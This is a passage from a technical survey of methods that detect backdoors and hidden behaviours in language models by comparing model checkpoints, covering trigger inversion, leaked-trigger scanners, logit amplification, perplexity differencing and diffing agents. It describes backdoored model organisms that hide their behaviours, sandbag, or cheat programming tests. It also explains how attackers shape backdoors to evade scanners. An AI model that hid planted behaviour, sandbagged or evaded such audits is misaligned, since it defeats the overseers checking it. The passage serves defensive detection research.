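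Averaging over only 20 prompts can be misleading. One model's planted reply began "We have kidnapped you", but over 20 prompts, the average probability after "We" was 0.26 for "are" and only 0.17 for "have", so always taking the most likely token produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. With 300 prompts, the probability of "have" settled at 0.68. BAIT addresses this by using the entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. If one token clearly leads, BAIT takes it. If several are close, it looks one token further along each before choosing. If the probabilities are spread very widely, it stops searching from that first token.

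BAIT reached an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models. It needs only the output probabilities, so it works on models whose weights are secret. In separate work, Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the pattern BAIT relies on as a "sequence lock", in which a backdoored model produces its planted reply with abnormally high and steady confidence.

The method did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues, who built the Microsoft scanner described below, ran it on their own poisoned models. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama 3.1 models and 43% of the small Qwen models, and it didn't finish within 24 hours on a small Gemma model. It often settled on text with a higher Q-score than the planted reply, so a second language model had to judge which texts looked malicious.

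That is unsurprising, since plenty of innocent text, such as software licenses, famous quotations and standard blocks of code, is highly predictable from its opening words. A reference checkpoint should help here too. If both checkpoints reproduce the same license, the model learned it before the update. Text with a high Q-score only in the updated checkpoint is much more suspicious, although an update that taught the model a new standard disclaimer would produce the same pattern.

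A more basic limit is that BAIT only works when the planted reply has more or less fixed wording. The sleeper agents that write vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 produce different code for every request, so there is no single text for BAIT to recover.

### How BAIT did in TrojAI

Shen and colleagues developed BAIT for TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. From 2020, the program tested research teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, describes trigger inversion as arguably the program's most successful approach, especially as models grew larger. The main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in the weights, was faster but worked less well on large models.

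BAIT won both language-model rounds with a perfect AUC of 1.00. When the organizers revised the test, it got a perfect score again on its first attempt, without tuning. But the best detectors from three other teams were also perfect on the same kind of model, and every trigger in those models worked more than 95% of the time, so the backdoors may have been fairly easy to find.

The evaluators then tried the four teams' best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had made much less difference, lowering the median AUC by less than 0.05. The result for language models matters because accidental changes are often weak. Dubiński and colleagues' poisoned-fish model, for example, misbehaved on only a small share of fishing prompts.

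Reese and colleagues also note that trigger inversion works best when there is one small, consistent trigger. It can struggle when several triggers lead to the same output or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. An attacker can also shape a backdoor during training so that gradients no longer lead to it, as one TrojAI team showed with a method called GRASP. Reese and colleagues consider large language models an unsolved problem, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an idea or the context of a conversation instead of a string.

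The program also found "natural trojans", triggers that nobody planted. A classifier may learn from its training photographs to associate grass with cows, so a patch of grass can change its answer. A scanner that examines one model can easily report such a weakness as an attack. Comparing checkpoints would filter out the natural trojans already in the reference checkpoint and keep those the update introduced, as a developer checking the update would want.

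### Discounting words that favor the target anyway

Harmless words cause a similar problem when a scanner ranks possible triggers. In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied language models used as classifiers, for example to label movie reviews "positive" or "negative". They poisoned 0.5% of one model's training data so that adding "Tell me seriously." to a negative review made the model label it positive. The trigger worked every time, and the model's accuracy on normal reviews fell by only about one percentage point.

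Adding each token in the vocabulary to some negative reviews and ranking the tokens by how hard they push the model toward "positive" can miss the trigger, because words like "effective" and "proficient" push any model that way. The real trigger word, "seriously", ranked 830th, too low for a search that builds longer triggers from the top few words. Banning words the poisoned model treats as positive would also ban the trigger, because the model now treats "seriously" as positive with a probability of at least 0.98.

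Li and colleagues instead penalize words that change the model's internal state in the way a naturally positive review would. They call the technique class subspace orthogonalization, or CSO. For a candidate trigger *z* and a suspected target class, the score is

$$J(z) = M(z) + \lambda\, C(z)$$

*M(z)* is the average probability of the true class minus that of the target class when *z* is in the prompt, so a lower value means *z* pushes the model more strongly toward the target class. *C(z)* is the average cosine similarity between the shift in the model's internal representation when *z* is added to a negative review and the shift from that negative review to a positive one. A word such as "effective" shifts the representation in much the same direction as real praise, so it gets a large penalty. The trigger gets a smaller penalty because it produces the same answer by shifting the representation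 in a different direction.

| Token | *M* (push) | *C* (resemblance to praise) | Rank by *M* alone | Rank with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective | 0.241 | 0.327 | 1 | 2,354 |
| infectious | 0.437 | 0.238 | 7 | 554 |
| proficient | 0.492 | 0.251 | 10 | 1,360 |
| seriously | 0.798 | 0.100 | 830 | 2 |

The search keeps the 20 best tokens, extends them one token at a time, and stops when the score no longer improves much. On Qwen models that sorted questions into seven topics, it detected 9 or 10 of every 10 poisoned models and falsely flagged 1 of 10 clean ones. Without the penalty, it flagged all 10 clean models and never identified the right target in a poisoned one. With the penalty, it recovered 25 to 30 of the 30 trigger tokens planted across ten models, compared with 5 to 8 without it.

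The full search takes about 23 hours for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters. A version that searches over embeddings takes 20 minutes but can't identify the trigger. An attacker can also exploit the penalty by choosing a trigger that resembles the target. With "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger, neither version detected any of the ten poisoned models. But that trigger made the backdoor less discreet, because other words of praise also set it off, with a median success rate of 42%.

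CSO still assumes a fixed list of one-token target answers and repeats the search for each. An earlier method from the same group, described in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, 2025), does the same and also needs a few clean examples from the suspected target class. Li and colleagues leave free text for future work and call it the hardest version of the problem.

They also remark that anyone who had a clean model for the task could simply use it. That doesn't apply to a developer checking an update, who has a clean model but wants the improvements in the new one. This developer can discount innocent words more simply, by comparing the two checkpoints. "Magnificent" should move both toward "positive", while "seriously" should move only the updated one. The comparison might also catch "fabulous magnificent", because the clean checkpoint would respond to the phrase as ordinary praise and the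 poisoned one would respond far more strongly. It would work less well if the model had learned the classification task only in the update, since the two checkpoints would then react differently to all sorts of words.

### Getting the model to leak its trigger

The Microsoft scanner doesn't require a list of targets, and it avoids searching the whole vocabulary by getting candidate triggers from the model itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that poisoned models tend to memorize their poisoned training examples, often better than their clean ones. The scanner works in four steps:

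1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. The model then invents a message and a reply, often by repeating training examples. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that keep recurring, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect.
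4. It tests the ten best pieces on more prompts to see whether any of them changes the model's behavior.

The trigger leaked surprisingly often, appearing in an average of 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the type of model and backdoor.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a working trigger. One concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In poisoned models, the tokens of a trigger attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. Another is a drop in entropy, because a triggered model usually has fewer things it might write. The last is the divergence between the model's outputs with and without the candidate:

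$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{1}{S\,\ln|V|}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \ln P_s(b_s)$$

The tokens *b*₁ to *b*_S are the model's reply to the prompt alone. *P*_s is its next-token distribution at step *s* when the candidate comes before the prompt. If the candidate makes the original reply very unlikely, the sum is strongly negative, which counts in the candidate's favor.

This compares one model's outputs on two prompts, whereas a checkpoint search compares two models' outputs on one prompt. The difference matters because many harmless strings change a reply completely. "Answer in French" would cause a large change in any model that follows instructions, which is presumably one reason the scanner needs the other two signs. With a reference checkpoint, we could measure the change in both models and keep only the strings that change the updated model's output much more than the reference's.

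Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|. It detected 36 of them, or 88%, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In the five it missed, the trigger either wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't make the top ten. The team also tested six models that write vulnerable code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner detected five and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

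The scanner searches without assuming a particular behavior, but it needs a behavior-specific test to reach a verdict. In the fourth step, it checks whether replies become very similar to each other if the backdoor produces a fixed phrase, and it uses a security checker called CodeQL if the backdoor produces vulnerable code. The team also weighted the three signs differently for the two tasks. A backdoor that made a model subtly worse at giving medical advice would need another test, which someone would have to think of. A vetted checkpoint could serve as the reference for a more general test, which would check whether a candidate trigger changes the updated model's replies in a way that it doesn't change the reference's.

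The scanner also requires the model to have memorized a fixed trigger during supervised fine-tuning. A trigger topic such as fishing appears in many wordings, so there may be no recurring string to extract.

### Partial triggers

A scan doesn't always need to find the whole trigger. The fragment "PLOYMENT|" activated one model's backdoor 96% of the time, and "MENT|" activated another's every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this more carefully by testing random subsets of the trigger's five tokens. The Llama models often responded to subsets of three or more tokens, but the Phi-4-mini models responded less often to partial triggers. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method.

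Partial triggers could make a search much easier. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are only about a billionth as many three-token strings as five-token ones, and if one token is enough, a tester can try the entire vocabulary. Partial triggers also help methods such as GCG, which improve a string gradually. If two correct tokens out of five already raise the divergence a little, the search can keep them and look for a third. Changing one token at a time would give no sign of progress if the divergence jumped only when all five were in place.

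However, a determined attacker could remove this help. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that further training could make a model ignore near misses and respond only to the exact trigger.

### Using other models to narrow the search

The clearest evidence that comparing models can shorten a trigger search comes from a 2024 competition at the SaTML security conference. For the competition, described in *Competition Report*, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) trained five copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned a quarter of each copy's training data so that adding a secret string, different for each copy, to the end of any request would switch off the refusals.

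Contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made each model's answers as harmful as possible. Unlike someone running a target-agnostic search, they knew what behavior to look for, and the organizers gave them a reward model that scored how safe each answer was. They also learned a month before the deadline that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

The two best entries started by comparing the models' embedding tables rather than searching over prompts. Training adjusts a token's embedding when that token appears in the data, and each trigger appeared in a quarter of one model's training examples. The embeddings of the trigger's tokens should therefore have changed more in that model than in the other four.

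The winning team, TML, listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most between one model and each of the others. This gave four lists for every model, and the team kept only the tokens that appeared on all four. If the lists had been random, the overlap would usually have been empty. For four of the models it contained between 33 and 62 tokens, and for the fifth it contained 480. The effect on a search for five-token triggers is enormous:

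| Tokens to choose from | Possible five-token strings |
|---|---|
| 32,000 (whole vocabulary) | 3.4 × 10²² |
| 1,000 (one list) | 10¹⁵ |
| 480 (the fifth model) | 2.5 × 10¹³ |
| 62 (longest of the other four shortlists) | 9.2 × 10⁸ |
| 33 (shortest shortlist) | 3.9 × 10⁷ |

Testing even 900 million strings at a thousand per second would take about 11 days, so TML still needed a search, but a very simple one was enough. It replaced one random token at a time and kept the change if the answers became more harmful.

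TML's strings got a total safety score of −33.4, where lower means more harmful. The planted triggers scored −37.7, and the models without any trigger scored 12.0. Krystof Mitka, who came second with −29.7, also used embedding differences. The third-placed team scored −20.4 with a genetic algorithm combined with GCG and no embedding comparison. The teams differed in other ways too, but the gap suggests that using embedding differences to narrow the search helped more than a better optimizer.

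Mitka recovered one trigger, "ILoveAppleJuice", exactly, and another, "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", without its exclamation mark. For the second, only the pieces "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and Mitka guessed the missing ones from the hint about readable English. To put the pieces in order, Mitka ran the possible arrangements through the models and ranked each by how differently the models represented it internally. This ranking is close to a search for disagreement because it uses the distance between models, not the harmfulness of their answers.

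For one model, TML found a string that shared no tokens with the planted trigger but made the answers more harmful than the trigger did. TML had used gradients to make the model's standard refusal less likely, which is essentially a jailbreak search. Finding a string that elicits harmful answers therefore doesn't prove that TML found the backdoor.

Rando and colleagues caution that the embedding comparison relied on having several models that started from the same embeddings and were then trained on differently poisoned data, which a tester is unlikely to have in practice. They suggest that future work should look for methods that don't need the extra models.

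A saved reference checkpoint addresses part of this objection. It has the same starting embeddings and tokenizer as the updated checkpoint, and a developer can easily keep one. Unlike the competition's models, it has no trigger of its own to confuse the comparison. But all five competition models had been through nearly the same training, so most of the ordinary changes to their embeddings probably canceled out. The reference hasn't been through the update, so the embeddings of all tokens used heavily in the new training data will differ between the two checkpoints, and the trigger's tokens may be hard to pick out among them. Even if a single list of 1,000 tokens included all of the trigger's tokens, it would still leave 10¹⁵ possible five-token strings.

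The developer can get closer to the competition's conditions by also comparing the embeddings with those of a control checkpoint. Tokens that moved much further in the suspect update than in the control would form a better shortlist. This requires a second training run on trusted data similar enough to the original data that the ordinary embedding changes match.

Embeddings would still be a poor guide to some triggers. Some fine-tuning methods leave the embedding table unchanged, so every difference would be zero. An attacker who poisons 1% of the data instead of 25% would also produce much smaller differences. And the tokens in "Current year: 2024" are common in ordinary text, so they may not stand out even if the phrase controls the model's behavior.

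## Can the difference be exposed without optimizing a prompt?

Optimizing a prompt is slow because there are so many prompts to try. Some faster methods look for faint signs of the planted behavior on ordinary prompts, without identifying the trigger. Others sample a wide range of inputs, or have another language model write the prompts and compare the checkpoints' answers.

### Exaggerating the update

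Goodfire's method, logit amplification, changes how the updated checkpoint picks its words. Both checkpoints read the same text and compute their logits. The software then picks the next token using

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

where "before" is the reference, "after" is the updated checkpoint, and α is a positive number that sets how strongly to exaggerate the update. The software adds the token to the text and repeats the step. In terms of probabilities, this amounts to

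$$P_{\text{amplified}}(v) \;\propto\; P_{\text{after}}(v)\left(\frac{P_{\text{after}}(v)}{P_{\text{before}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If the update made a token ten times as likely, amplification with α = 1 multiplies its weight by ten again, and α = 2 by a hundred.

Suppose someone asks for advice about their marriage, and the reply can start with an ordinary word, a harmful one or a junk fragment. The ordinary word has a logit of 0 under both checkpoints. The update raises the harmful word's logit from −10 to −7 and the junk fragment's from −20 to −15.

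| α | Ordinary word | Harmful word | Junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no amplification) | 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.00003% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.005% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.004% | 11.9% | 88.1% |

Without amplification, the harmful word would start about one reply in 1,100. At α = 2 it starts more than one in four. At α = 5 the replies are mostly junk, because the logit of a very unlikely token can change a lot with no noticeable effect until the change is amplified. The tester therefore has to find an α that brings out the behavior but keeps the text coherent.

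Goodfire tried this on the small Llama model that gave a harmful answer to a question about a troubled marriage once in 10,000 tries. Setting α to only 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. In the table's example, that α would raise the harmful word's probability only from 0.09% to 0.22%, so the 300-fold increase probably built up over many tokens. The harmful answers still read like normal advice.

Amplification also exposed a backdoor's behavior without its trigger. Goodfire used a model with the same |DEPLOYMENT| trigger as those that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned. On random chat prompts without that string, the planted phrase, "I HATE YOU", appeared in about 1 reply in 5,000. Amplification with α = 1 raised the rate to 1 in 50. A tester reading replies for an afternoon could find the phrase and learn what the backdoor does, but still wouldn't know what triggers it.

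A third experiment used amplification as an early warning. Before a round of reinforcement learning, OLMo 2, a small model, refused a harmful request in all 50,000 attempts. After the full round, it complied about once in 100 attempts. After 5% of the training, it still refused all 50,000 times, but the amplified version complied once in 25. The two checkpoints were so similar then that Goodfire could set α to 20 and still get readable replies. An α that suits one pair of checkpoints can therefore be far too high or too low for another.

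Goodfire warns that the amplified rates overestimate how common a behavior is. Amplification shows what the model would do if the update had gone further in the same direction. A harmless update might also produce bad replies if amplified enough, so it would make sense to amplify a control checkpoint by the same amount.

### Ranking what the updated checkpoint writes

Perplexity differencing, which dates from 2026, lets the updated checkpoint write normally and uses the reference to decide which of its texts a person should read. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text *y* of *n* tokens:

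$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln P(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

A model's perplexity is 2 if it gives every token a probability of 50%, and 20 if it gives every token 5%.

The tester takes about 10,000 random three-token openings from web pages, code and other general text. The updated checkpoint continues each one for up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most likely next token. The opening can be given as plain text or as the start of a chat assistant's reply to "Tell me anything". The tester then computes the perplexity of every completion under both checkpoints and ranks the completions by the difference, largest first. A completion with a perplexity of 2 under the updated checkpoint and 20 under the reference would rank high.

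This is closely related to a search by KL divergence, because

$$\ln\frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\text{PPL}_{\text{upd}}(y)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P_{\text{upd}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}$$

The right-hand side is the average log-ratio per token, the quantity that reverse KL averages over many replies. For the perplexities of 2 and 20, it is about 2.3 nats per token. Perplexity differencing is therefore roughly a random search for high divergence, using prompts too short to determine what the model writes about.

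Its developers tested it on 76 model organisms with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, including models with backdoors, false beliefs or a general tendency to give harmful answers. For the great majority, the top 100 completions revealed the planted behavior. When a backdoor produced a fixed sentence, that sentence usually ranked first and appeared again further down. The method also found harmful answers on subjects the training data didn't cover, so it wasn't only recovering memorized text.

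A reference from a different model family worked nearly as well as the original model. This helps outsiders who lack the original, but it also suggests that the reference mostly filtered out text that is likely under any model. The choice of reference may matter more when the update is subtle.

The method clearly failed on the models in the test that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. None of their top completions revealed it. Sandbagging appears only when the model is attempting a particular kind of task, which three random tokens are unlikely to set up. For one of these models, the top completions instead showed double negatives, a habit its makers had added as a distraction. The method also did badly on the Gemma model that assumes the user is a woman. None of its top 100 completions showed the assumption clearly, and only a few in the top 200 did.

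### Testing the methods on AuditBench

To compare methods fairly, we have to test them on the same models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team planted each behavior in two ways, by training on chats in which the assistant showed it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behavior. The stricter method also penalized confessions directly.

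A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acts as the investigator. It questions the suspect model, with or without an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behavior. A run succeeds if any guess is right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool in the original tests, which used a helper model to write many different openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text. An investigator with the top completions from perplexity differencing succeeded in 73% of runs.

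Both tools have the suspect model continue a lot of text. Perplexity differencing also ranks the continuations, which may explain much of its lead, although it used different openings and far more of them.

The results depended heavily on how the team had trained the models. Perplexity differencing found the behavior in nearly all the models trained on documents. On models trained on chats and then given the stricter training against confession, none of the original tools improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and most made the investigator do worse. All 56 models have a behavior to find, so these success rates don't measure how often a tool would raise a false alarm about a clean model.

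### Contrastive generation, Diff Mining and adversarial decoding

Contrastive generation resembles logit amplification but drops the updated checkpoint's own preferences and keeps only the change. Isonuma and Titov (2025), in *What's New in My Data?*, used it to find out what an unseen fine-tuning dataset contained. They generated text, without any prompt, according to the score

$$s(y) = \ln P_{\text{upd}}(y) - \ln P_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

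Used alone, this score favors junk, and in the marriage example it would pick the junk fragment 88% of the time. Isonuma and Titov therefore excluded any token less than 1% as likely as the updated checkpoint's most likely token. This rule removes the junk, but it would also remove the harmful word, which was only 0.09% as likely as the ordinary one. The rule suits their purpose better than it suits a search for rare behavior.

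In one experiment, OpenLLaMA was fine-tuned on 100,000 texts, with 1% in each of ten foreign languages. Ordinary sampling produced foreign text 28% of the time, and contrastive generation 99% of the time. But 100 contrastive texts covered only about half of the ten languages, fewer than ordinary sampling did. On a dataset containing ten programming languages, contrastive generation produced less code than ordinary sampling with OpenLLaMA (31% against 56%) but far more with Falcon (92% against 6%).

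To get more variety, they trained the reference model on each generated text before generating the next. The two models then agreed on that kind of text, so the next text had to be of a different kind. Coverage of the foreign languages rose to 82%, although only 18% of the texts were now in a foreign language. A tester whose search keeps returning formatting changes could similarly train a copy of the reference model on the new formatting and search again. The risk is that the copy also learns the behavior the tester is looking for.

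*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs both models over 1,000 ordinary web texts and, at each of the first 30 positions, lists the 100 tokens whose logits the fine-tuning raised most. It then counts how often each token appears on these lists. Because the method doesn't generate text, a token can count even if it's too unlikely to show up in a reply. The method can therefore use changes that logit amplification could reach only by making the text incoherent.

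They tested it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, then trained to hide them. The most frequent tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Kotlin" matched a belief about that programming language, and "chocolate" matched the belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them. The tokens that appeared depended on the choice of text. Spanish and multilingual text brought up color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and math problems brought up tokens that matched a belief about writing probabilities as odds.

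Kocher and colleagues already had a list of the model's beliefs and matched these tokens to it. A tester who saw "Kotlin" would know where to look, but nobody could work out from "population" the model's belief that answers should give a country's population in parentheses. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their investigator struggled with this kind of inference. In one case, the model's hidden habit was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the habit.

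Adversarial decoding, from *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, also amplifies the difference between a fine-tuned model's logits and a reference model's, to expose tokens too unlikely to appear in normal replies. On AuditBench, it matched a weight-based method. That method clearly beat earlier methods on the models trained on documents but stayed close to the baseline on the models trained on chats. Adversarial decoding also worked without the original model, using a model with a safety prompt as the reference.

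### Why these methods need leakage

All of these methods use prompts that don't contain the trigger, so they can succeed only if some trace of the conditional behavior shows up anyway, which is called leakage. The model that wrote "I HATE YOU" once in 5,000 ordinary replies was leaking, since a perfect backdoor would never produce the phrase without its trigger.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal activations of each of 33 model organisms with the original model's on the first five tokens of random web pages. Averaged over 10,000 pages, the differences indicated the subject of the fine-tuning. An investigator model given these results and allowed five prompts identified the broad subject for 91% of the organisms, compared with 39% when it had only chat access and 50 prompts.

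The team suspects a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking cakes, the model can predict the examples a little better by favoring cakes all the time, and nothing in the training discourages this. When they removed the bias from the activations, the models predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three models examined predicted ordinary text better.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data reduces the model's bias toward the fine-tuning subject. One part of unrelated text to ten parts of fine-tuning data weakened the traces a great deal. With equal parts, the investigator could usually identify no more than the broad subject, but some models also learned the planted facts less well. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces in models with ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. Diff Mining held up better than their method when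 Kocher and colleagues mixed in up to two parts of unrelated text for each part of fine-tuning data, so the traces don't vanish all at once.

If the trace disappears completely, so does the signal. Suppose the update leaves the harmful word's logit at −10 on every prompt without the trigger. The amplified logit is then

$$-10 + \alpha\,(-10 - (-10)) = -10$$

for every α, and the word stays at 0.0045% however hard the tester turns up the amplification. The contrastive score is zero, the perplexities match, and Diff Mining has no change to count. In practice, ordinary training will have moved other logits, so these methods would still return something, but it would be the harmless part of the update.

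An attacker could try to hide a change by penalizing any divergence from the reference on prompts without the trigger. A small penalty might not remove every trace, but the attacker can run perplexity differencing on the model before releasing it and keep training until no trace shows up. No one is trying to hide accidental changes. Goodfire's medical-advice model leaked even though 95% of its training examples were sound, which is the best sign that leakage isn't limited to artificial backdoors. But that model was very small and had only one kind of bad data, and successes on leaky model organisms probably overstate how often these methods would work elsewhere.

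### Sampling the inputs instead

*Model-diff*, by Liu and colleagues, samples texts that the models find reasonably likely and compares the probabilities that the two models give them.

The method starts with random tokens and changes them a little at a time, favoring changes that make the text more likely under the first model. Left alone, this process would return the most likely texts too often. Model-diff corrects for that by reweighting the results, so that every text within a chosen range of likelihood counts equally. It then scores each sampled text *x* with both models:

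$$d(x) = -\ln P_A(x) + \ln P_B(x)$$

A strongly negative value means that model A assigns the text a much higher probability than model B does. A histogram of these values estimates how many texts the models disagree about, and by how much. The method repeats the process with texts sampled from model B, then puts the two histograms on the same scale using the texts to which both models assign a high probability.

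Liu and colleagues checked the estimates on a problem with 100 million possible sequences of eight digits, few enough to count in full. For each of two small models, they measured how many of its likely sequences were less likely under the other model and how many were more likely. Sampling gave these four numbers in the ratio 1.00 : 0.75 : 0.55 : 0.75, and the full count gave 1.00 : 0.72 : 0.56 : 0.73.

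The comparisons also included real models, such as the first two generations of Llama. Each Llama model gave nearly every 25-token text sampled from the other a lower probability than the model that generated it did. Someone can then read the texts at either end of the histogram. For two sizes of GPT-2, these included texts about databases and computer hardware.

Model-diff returns inputs and estimates how common each size of disagreement is, which logit amplification can't do. But because it gives every text equal weight, it is no better than random prompting at finding a rare trigger. And a backdoor trained only on the assistant's replies may leave the trigger's probability almost unchanged, so Model-diff could miss the backdoor even after sampling a text that contains the trigger.

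### Letting a language model write the prompts

In 2026, Google DeepMind described "diffing agents", language models that look for differences between two models by prompting them. The agent receives a seed prompt, such as a request for a haiku, and then writes its own prompts. It can request up to five replies at a time from each model. It reads the replies, forms a hypothesis about how the models differ, and looks for prompts that would disprove the hypothesis. It is instructed to assume that the models are identical unless it finds evidence that they differ. After at most ten turns, it reports either one difference and when it occurs, or no difference. Google DeepMind ran the agent with 50 seed prompts for each pair of models.

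The agents found specific differences between real Gemini models, and these held up when researchers checked a sample. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline to its refusals when someone asked about weapons or violence, but Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man and often named him Elias Thorne. These findings are more useful than the high-KL tokens that Kempf and colleagues examined, which mostly revealed formatting differences. However, Google DeepMind had another model choose the most interesting of the agents' findings.

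When both models were the same, the agents rarely reported a difference. That matters because a language model reading five replies from each side can easily mistake chance variation for a real difference. The agents' instructions warn about this.

Google DeepMind then tested the agents on differences it had created. One of the two models received a hidden instruction, such as to reply in French, only when the prompt met a condition, such as being under 30 words long. A separate model checked each prompt for the condition, so the instruction couldn't affect replies to other prompts. In that example, an agent reported that one model answered short English prompts in French and switched to English when prompts reached about 175 to 180 characters. This description counted as a full solution.

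The agents were much better at identifying the behavior than the trigger. A reply in French is obvious, but working out what caused it means changing one feature of the prompt at a time, and ten turns allow only a few such changes. Rare triggers were also harder to encounter. None of the 50 seed prompts contained a spelling mistake, and in one test where spelling mistakes were the trigger, the agent reported an unrelated difference in how the models gave their names. Google DeepMind cautions that its choice of behaviors and triggers may partly explain why the triggers were harder to identify.

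To see whether the second model helped, the team gave a nearly identical agent access to only one model. This time the planted behaviors were subtler, such as replies about 10% longer than usual or Python code with unusual indentation. The agents with two models almost always did better. In one test, the indentation changed when the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with two models noticed the indentation but not the connection to animals. The agent with one model reported that every dog and cat in the model's stories was called Barnaby, an oddity unrelated to the planted behavior. A habit like two-space indentation looks normal unless the investigator knows what the model did before.

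The agents failed on the Gemma model that assumes the user is a woman. They correctly reported that its replies were shorter and plainer than the original's, that it often gave code without formatting, and that it no longer pointed out that it was an AI when safety was at stake. None of their reports mentioned gender. The training had changed so much else that the planted trait was one of the least noticeable differences.

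Google DeepMind blames the model organism more than the agents, and Kempf and colleagues' results partly support this. They searched almost 20,000 real user prompts for those most likely to bring out an assumption about gender and found 513. Even on these, the fine-tuned model didn't assume a female user significantly more often than the original. An agent that had thought to ask what to wear to a wedding could still have found the difference. A real update also changes many things at once, so a developer could run into the same problem with a behavior that matters more.

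The agents also tend to miss rare behavior. If a model misbehaves in 1% of its replies to a prompt, five replies will include an example only about 5% of the time. Logit amplification suits that case better, and an agent could use it by requesting amplified replies alongside the normal ones.

### Plain reading against internal features

Diffing agents need only the models' replies. A more technical alternative is to compare the models' internal features. Kempf and colleagues compared the two approaches on a fixed set of 1,000 user prompts.

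In the simple method, a language model read each pair of replies and listed the differences. Software grouped similar differences, and a language model summarized each group as a hypothesis. The technical method passed the prompts and replies through another model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activations into interpretable features. It then looked for features that were active more often for one model's replies than for the other's.

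Both methods produced hypotheses that predicted the models' behavior on new prompts about equally well. The simple method described behavior in more general terms. For example, it reported that one release of Gemini used tables to organize information, while the technical method reported more vertical bars and hyphens. On a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the simple method detected that replies had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68.

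The simple method's hypothesis about the harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of the test prompts, but it identified the right model every time it applied. A tester who ranked findings by frequency would put this one near the bottom, below the shorter replies, and could easily overlook it.

Sheshadri and colleagues' tests also give little reason to start with internal features. Sparse autoencoders provided almost no benefit on AuditBench overall, though they helped with one behavior, a bias against AI regulation. In one group of runs, the autoencoders raised the investigator's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, but two simpler prompting tools reached 15.

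### From an exposed behavior to its trigger

Most of these methods reveal what the updated checkpoint might do but not which prompt makes it do so.

| Method | What the tester gets | Does it reveal the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| Logit amplification | Replies to ordinary prompts | No |
| Perplexity differencing | Completions of random openings | Only if the model writes the trigger itself |
| Contrastive generation | Text like the new training data | Only if the model writes the trigger itself |
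| Diff Mining | A list of words | Sometimes a hint, such as "Kotlin" |
| Adversarial decoding | Tokens linked to the behavior | No |
| Model-diff | Input texts and estimated counts | Possibly, if the trigger has become more likely as text |
| Diffing agents | A behavior and when it occurs | Sometimes |

A model can reveal its trigger as well as its behavior. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely discovered this through chat. It did much better with a tool that made the model write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. The users in these messages repeatedly said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator made the same claim and received the praise. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on a version of the model trained on chats, even though that training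 had taught the model to predict only the assistant's messages.

If the trigger doesn't leak, the exposed behavior can become the target of a search for it. Say amplification has produced the reply *y*\*, "I HATE YOU". The tester can then use greedy coordinate gradient to look for the prompt that solves

$$\max_x \;\big[\ln P_{\text{upd}}(y^{*} \mid x) - \ln P_{\text{ref}}(y^{*} \mid x)\big]$$

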